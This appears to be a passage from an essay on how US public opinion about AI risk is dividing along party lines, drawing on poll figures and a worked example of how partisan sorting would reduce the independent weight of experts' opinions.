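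Ordinary voters present the same difficulty. In YouGov's survey of February and March, Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to worry about technology's effect on the environment (75 per cent against 39) and on economic inequality (70 against 44). Republicans were more likely to worry about its effect on moral values (75 against 63). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that both parties want government to keep AI under human control, and that about eight in ten Americans call this very or extremely important. But "human control" might mean preventing a machine from seizing power or keeping a computer from deciding who gets a loan.

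A question about human survival can combine different fears. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. Many of the 52 per cent may doubt AI safety researchers' central claim that a system could turn against people without anyone ordering it to.

### The politics of the safety community

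Most effective altruists place themselves on the left, according to the community's own survey. The polls from 2023 suggest that this doesn't explain their fear of AI, because conservatives were then slightly more worried than liberals. If the community had recruited at random from everyone who was worried, and liberals and conservatives were equally numerous, slightly fewer than half its recruits would have been liberals. Its left-wing majority more likely comes from where it recruits, since its members are mostly young and often went to leading universities.

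Public opinion is only a rough guide to the views of a group this unusual, and left-wing computer scientists might have had reasons for alarm that other liberals lacked. But many of the group's members had reached their view well before 2023. Neither party's voters clearly shared that view at the time, so these members could hardly have been following their party.

By contrast, a student who joined in autumn 2026 may have been a liberal before she worried about AI, and may have heard that liberals worry about it and that Trump calls the danger a hoax. She may still have good reasons for her view, but an outsider could now attribute it to her politics. Conservatives curious about the subject may also stay away from a community they see as liberal, which would make it more politically uniform.

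### What sorting would do to the evidence

People's opinions on AI seem to have begun to match their party's, a process called partisan sorting, but the polls do not show why. Liberals may have responded to the break-ins and resignations of 2026, while Trump's dismissals kept conservatives from doing the same. Or liberals may have turned against AI because they associate it with Trump and the executives who visit him. Either way, party would be affecting how people respond to the same news.

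The clearest sign of a political divide is in Pew's figures on confidence in government. Republicans were the more distrustful party in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and Democrats were in February 2026, when Trump was. The simplest explanation is that people trust the government more when their own party runs it. The Republican shift doesn't just reflect a warmer view of the industry. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41 to 35 per cent between 2025 and 2026.

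Opinion on AI could divide much further along party lines, because few voters have thought hard about AI, and party leaders can easily persuade people with weak opinions on a subject. Only 6 per cent of the voters in the poll Jain describes ranked AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that highly.

The formula for the effective number of independent opinions shows what would happen if AI researchers' views also split by party. Suppose a large group of equally accurate researchers is half liberal and half conservative, and any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.2. Their average estimate of the danger is as accurate as that of 1/0.2, or 5, independent experts. Now suppose each side begins to follow its party, and the correlation rises to 0.6 within each party and falls to −0.2 between the parties. The average correlation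 across the whole group is still 0.2, so the group's estimate is still as accurate as that of 5 independent experts. The liberals' average alone, however, would be only as accurate as that of 1/0.6, or about 1.7, independent experts.

A group with nine liberals for every conservative would be worth about 2.2 independent opinions, because it would have too few conservatives to offset the liberals' errors. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why political sorting would do more damage to a one-sided field than to a mixed one. Likewise, if conservatives came to dismiss the danger out of loyalty to the president, a hundred of them would provide little more reassurance than two.

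If opinion on AI risk divided by party, people who disagreed with their own party would be more informative. A Republican who warns of catastrophe while his president calls it a hoax risks annoying his own side, and so does a Democrat who says the danger is exaggerated. Opinions recorded before 2024 are useful for a similar reason, because neither side then had much to gain from adopting them. To find out how much party matters now, pollsters would need to follow the same people over time. Annenberg has questioned the same 1,241 people twice in 2026, but none of its published questions is about extinction.
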